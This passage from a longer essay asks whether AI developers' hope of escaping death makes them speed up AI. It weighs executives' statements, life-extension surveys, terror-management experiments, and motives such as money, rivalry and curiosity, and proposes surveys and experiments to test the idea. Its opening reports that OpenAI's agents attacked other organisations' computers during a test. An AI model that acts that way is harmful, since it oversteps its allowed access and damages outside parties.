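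Amodei's father had already died when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January. Haggstrom complains that in that essay Amodei insisted on pushing AI capabilities forward. Amodei says he has since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' computers during a test. His father's death can't explain the change, because it happened long before. It might still influence how far he is willing to go, since he wants to pace AI development rather than halt it.

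His father's death is also a different motive from the one in the hypothesis, which is the hope of escaping death oneself. Faster AI can't save his father, but it could spare other families the same loss, and that is a reason to want cures soon.

Essays by chief executives are weak evidence because they also have to serve the company. Executives' personal investments are better evidence. In 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that wants to add ten years to healthy human life. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* notes that he has also talked about uploading his brain to the cloud. He evidently takes longer life seriously, but he doesn't necessarily want superintelligence sooner as a result, because he will need it less if Retro succeeds.

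The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He also invests in technology companies, so it is hard to know how much of his enthusiasm comes from wanting to save lives.

Other people have asked for delay despite strong personal reasons to hurry. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an AI professor hopes that new models will disappoint, even though she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother had breast cancer at 45, and surgeons removed the professor's own ovaries a few weeks before she wrote the article. Fifteen years earlier, she and Amodei had met at Stanford to discuss their shared dream of using AI to detect cancer, and he became her mentor.

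She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, so she lacks one of the four beliefs and her case is not a clean test. But she says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence is a better counterexample. Its author has hoped since fifteen that science would advance fast enough to save their grandparents, who are now in their nineties. The author thinks that hastening advanced AI may be the grandparents' best chance of living more than a few more years, but still wants AI development to slow down, because nobody could recover from a catastrophe. A commenter on the post describes thinking about the question while their wife was dying, and deciding in favour of caution even though people like her would not benefit.

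These few people chose to write in public, and none of them runs an AI company. They show that someone can strongly hope to escape death and still choose caution, but they don't show how many people in the industry do.

### How many people want a much longer life

Surveys suggest that only a minority of people want to live for centuries, though the answers depend heavily on the question. The wish could therefore distinguish AI developers from other people.

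In 2013, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. About 38% said yes and 56% said no. Yet 68% thought that most other people would want the treatments.

When Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults what age they would want to live to, the average answer was 91. Only 11% gave an age above 100, and 5% above 120. The question did not mention any treatment, so many people were probably imagining life in a very old body.

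People are more interested in living longer when a survey question rules out ageing. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* reports that 61% would pause their biological age if they could, but 64% would accept a shorter life if it meant no physical or mental decline. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, from an advocacy site, describes a YouGov poll of about 1,200 people in which 19% wanted to live forever and another 42% wanted more than a normal lifespan. Younger people were more likely to want to live forever (24%) than people over 55 (13%), although older people have less time left.

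AI developers may well view life extension differently from the public. *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports, from a review of earlier work, that men and less religious people tend to favour indefinite life extension more, and both groups may be overrepresented in AI laboratories. But Pew Research Center found in 2013 that gender, education and religious practice were at most weakly related to Americans' views on radical life extension, so AI researchers' demographics are not a reliable guide to what they want.

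Wanting to live longer is also different from fearing death. *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* cites earlier studies in which people who feared death more, or accepted it less, tended to want longer lives. It adds that perhaps only a minority want to overcome death completely. A developer could belong to that minority without especially fearing death, because he enjoys life and expects to keep enjoying it.

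### Reminders of death in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to measure how thoughts of death affect people's opinions. According to terror management theory, knowing that we will die would terrify us if we had no defences, so we cling to things that promise to outlast us, such as religion, nation and achievement. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others about dental pain or watching television. Both groups then do a short unrelated task and rate an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that the people who wrote about death will rate it more harshly.

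If this were right, developers who thought often about death might cling harder to a technology they hoped would end it. Early results looked strong. *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) cites a review of 277 experiments that found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and people's responses. A later review that examined the methods more closely found a correlation about half as large.

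Large replications have mostly failed. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a classic experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 people and could not reproduce the result, with or without help from the original researchers. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Treger and colleagues also failed to find the effect in five studies, though they had not designed them as exact replications and don't think the failures refute the theory. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports further failures with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

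The reminders may be too weak. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether writing about death makes people think about it. About 3,400 students in 22 laboratories wrote about either death or dental pain, and some then filled in word fragments such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six people.

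A few experiments deal with life extension itself. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017) found in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* that reminders of death increased support for indefinite life extension among less religious people and weakened their belief in an afterlife. In *Natural but not supernatural literal immortality affirmation*, 360 atheists read about either an afterlife or medical life extension. Reminders of death then made those who had read about an afterlife defend their worldview more strongly, but not those who had read about life extension.

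Both results fit the idea that life extension comforts people who don't expect a heaven, but they rely on the kind of death reminder that has failed in larger studies. Smaller studies in this area are also easy to overinterpret. Lifshin and colleagues reminded 110 students of death and then had them read about life extension, an afterlife or, as a control, teleportation. They report in their abstract that reading about life extension significantly reduced men's thoughts of death compared with the control. But only 34 of the students were men, and the clear difference was between those who read about life extension and those who read about an afterlife. Men who read about life extension averaged 1.6 death-related words, compared with 2.1 for men who read about teleportation, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

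In *Will Life Extension Affect Our Social Judgments*, Helm, Lifshin and colleagues varied people's hope of escaping death rather than their fear of it. People who read that indefinite life extension was plausible supported harsher punishments for wrongdoers than people who read that it wasn't. Perhaps a crime seems worse when its victim could have lived for centuries. If so, the same thought might make people less willing to risk everyone's life by launching an AI, though the researchers didn't test this.

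The experiments on attitudes to machines concern robots. *Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024), a study of 196 people, found that reminders of death increased trust in a robot surgeon that did not look very human, but not in a more human-like one. *Humanoid versus non-humanoid robots*, by Liu, Wan and Yi, found in six studies that the reminders made customers more reluctant to use human-like service robots. Neither result shows whether someone who fears death would want companies to build superintelligence sooner.

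So the laboratory evidence is too weak to support the hypothesis, but the failed experiments don't count for much against it either, because writing about death for a few minutes is very different from watching a parent die. A developer also doesn't need an unconscious defence against terror to want a cure for ageing. He may have thought about it for years and be able to explain exactly why he wants one.

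### Whether the hope is a substitute for religion

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker portrays Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence, space settlement and immortality as an ideology of technological salvation. Prospect similarly argues that the people accelerating AI imagine catastrophe as a possible route to something greater, perhaps including immortality, and so most fear moving too slowly.

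Some evidence suggests that escaping death through technology appeals more to people who don't expect a religious afterlife. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, asked 1,007 people to judge a scientist who copies his mind into a computer while his body dies. On a seven-point scale of moral approval, people who believed in no afterlife averaged 4.6, those who were unsure 4.2, and believers 3.9. The differences are modest and don't show that disbelief caused the approval. Pew's 2013 results also count against the idea that people simply replace hope of heaven with hope in medicine, since religious belief and practice hardly predicted what people thought of radical life extension.

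The hope of escaping death can resemble a religious hope and still be reasonable. People have prayed for relief from disease throughout history, and antibiotics eventually cured many infections. A treatment for ageing would have to be shown in trials to make patients live longer. The comparison with religion becomes more damaging if people who expect a cure keep postponing its date without becoming less confident that it is coming.

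Prospect also suggests how hope could mislead even people who don't fear death. The philosopher Günther Anders, writing after Hiroshima, argued that people could now produce far more than they could imagine. They can easily picture one dead child, but not human extinction. A developer who remembers his father in hospital knows what a cure would have meant, but he may know "loss of control" only as a phrase in a report. He could accept too much risk because he can imagine the benefit better than the harm.

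Haggstrom suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes shape his conclusions. He thinks glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than money does, and cites the rousing end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he thinks Amodei casts himself as a hero leading humanity to a glorious future. Haggstrom worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead at full speed. Amodei has since called for a slowdown and delayed Anthropic's next training run, which is some evidence against Haggstrom's suspicion.

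Even a strong wish to escape death doesn't make someone's argument wrong. Bostrom's break-even formula gives the same answer whether the person using it is terrified of death or indifferent to it, and any reader can check the algebra. But nobody can check an estimate of the launch risk in the same way. When a company says its system is probably safe, outsiders have to rely partly on its judgement, so it matters what the people making that judgement want to be true.

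Amodei's proposal would help with this. He wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees, and he has committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators don't want to die either, but they would not have spent years building the system or promising what it would do.

### Money, rivalry and curiosity

Besides the hope of a longer life, people who build AI may have more ordinary reasons to hurry, such as money. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion in total, or about $11 million each on average. It also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*.

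For an ordinary engineer, money is a much stronger selfish reason to work fast than the hope of living longer. If 10,000 engineers together brought a cure for ageing forward by a year, the average contribution would be less than an hour. A 40-year-old engineer gains almost nothing from a cure that arrives an hour sooner, but she keeps her salary and shares. The hope of curing ageing could still attract her to the work as a cause, as the hope of curing cancer attracts people to cancer research. But living longer is a selfish reason to hurry mainly for the few people whose decisions could shift the date by months.

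The people who build AI also face rivals. A chief executive who expects a competitor to launch anyway may see little point in waiting, however long he wants to live. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian governments, and he wants both an agreement among companies in democratic countries and a global one. Someone could hold this view without wanting to extend their own life.

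Curiosity is another motive, and may be the hardest to admit to. According to The New Yorker, Bostrom once asked Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, why he continued research he thought governments would misuse. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

These motives are enough to explain a race. Companies have raced to build search engines and smartphones without expecting either to help people escape death. If AI developers stopped hoping for a cure for ageing, most would probably keep working at much the same speed.

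The hope may have more influence as an argument that developers use to persuade other people. Altman has suggested that AI with ten gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, explains that such promises are powerful because, if they are true, anyone who slows AI down for safety seems to be letting patients die. Amodei now says that talk of curing cancer has become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that the way to fix this is to actually cure cancer.

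### What would show that the hope speeds AI up

A good first step would be an anonymous survey of people who work at AI companies. It would ask about the four beliefs, their age and health, whether their parents are alive, how many shares they own, how dangerous they think AI is and how fast they want it to advance. If the hypothesis is right, people who hold all four beliefs should want AI to advance faster than those who hold only three, even when they own a similar number of shares and give similar estimates of the danger. If the hope affects them through wishful thinking, they should also give lower estimates of the danger than colleagues with the same technical knowledge.

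A single survey couldn't rule out the reverse, that people who already want to build AI adopt the hope to justify it. Surveying the same people every year would help, because some of them will fall ill or learn that a parent is dying, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who wants to save her mother should become more impatient for AI after the diagnosis and less impatient after her mother's death. If she remains just as impatient for years afterwards, a wish to spare other families would be a better explanation.

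An experiment would be the most direct test of whether the hope of escaping death makes AI developers hurry. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of developers to read good evidence that ordinary medicine might end ageing without superintelligence, and the other half to read an equally hopeful article about clean energy. Both groups would then say how long they would delay a launch that carried a 20% risk. If the hope of escaping death does make them hurry, those who read about medicine should be willing to wait longer. The researchers would need about 400 developers in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, and they could recruit that many only with the help of several companies.
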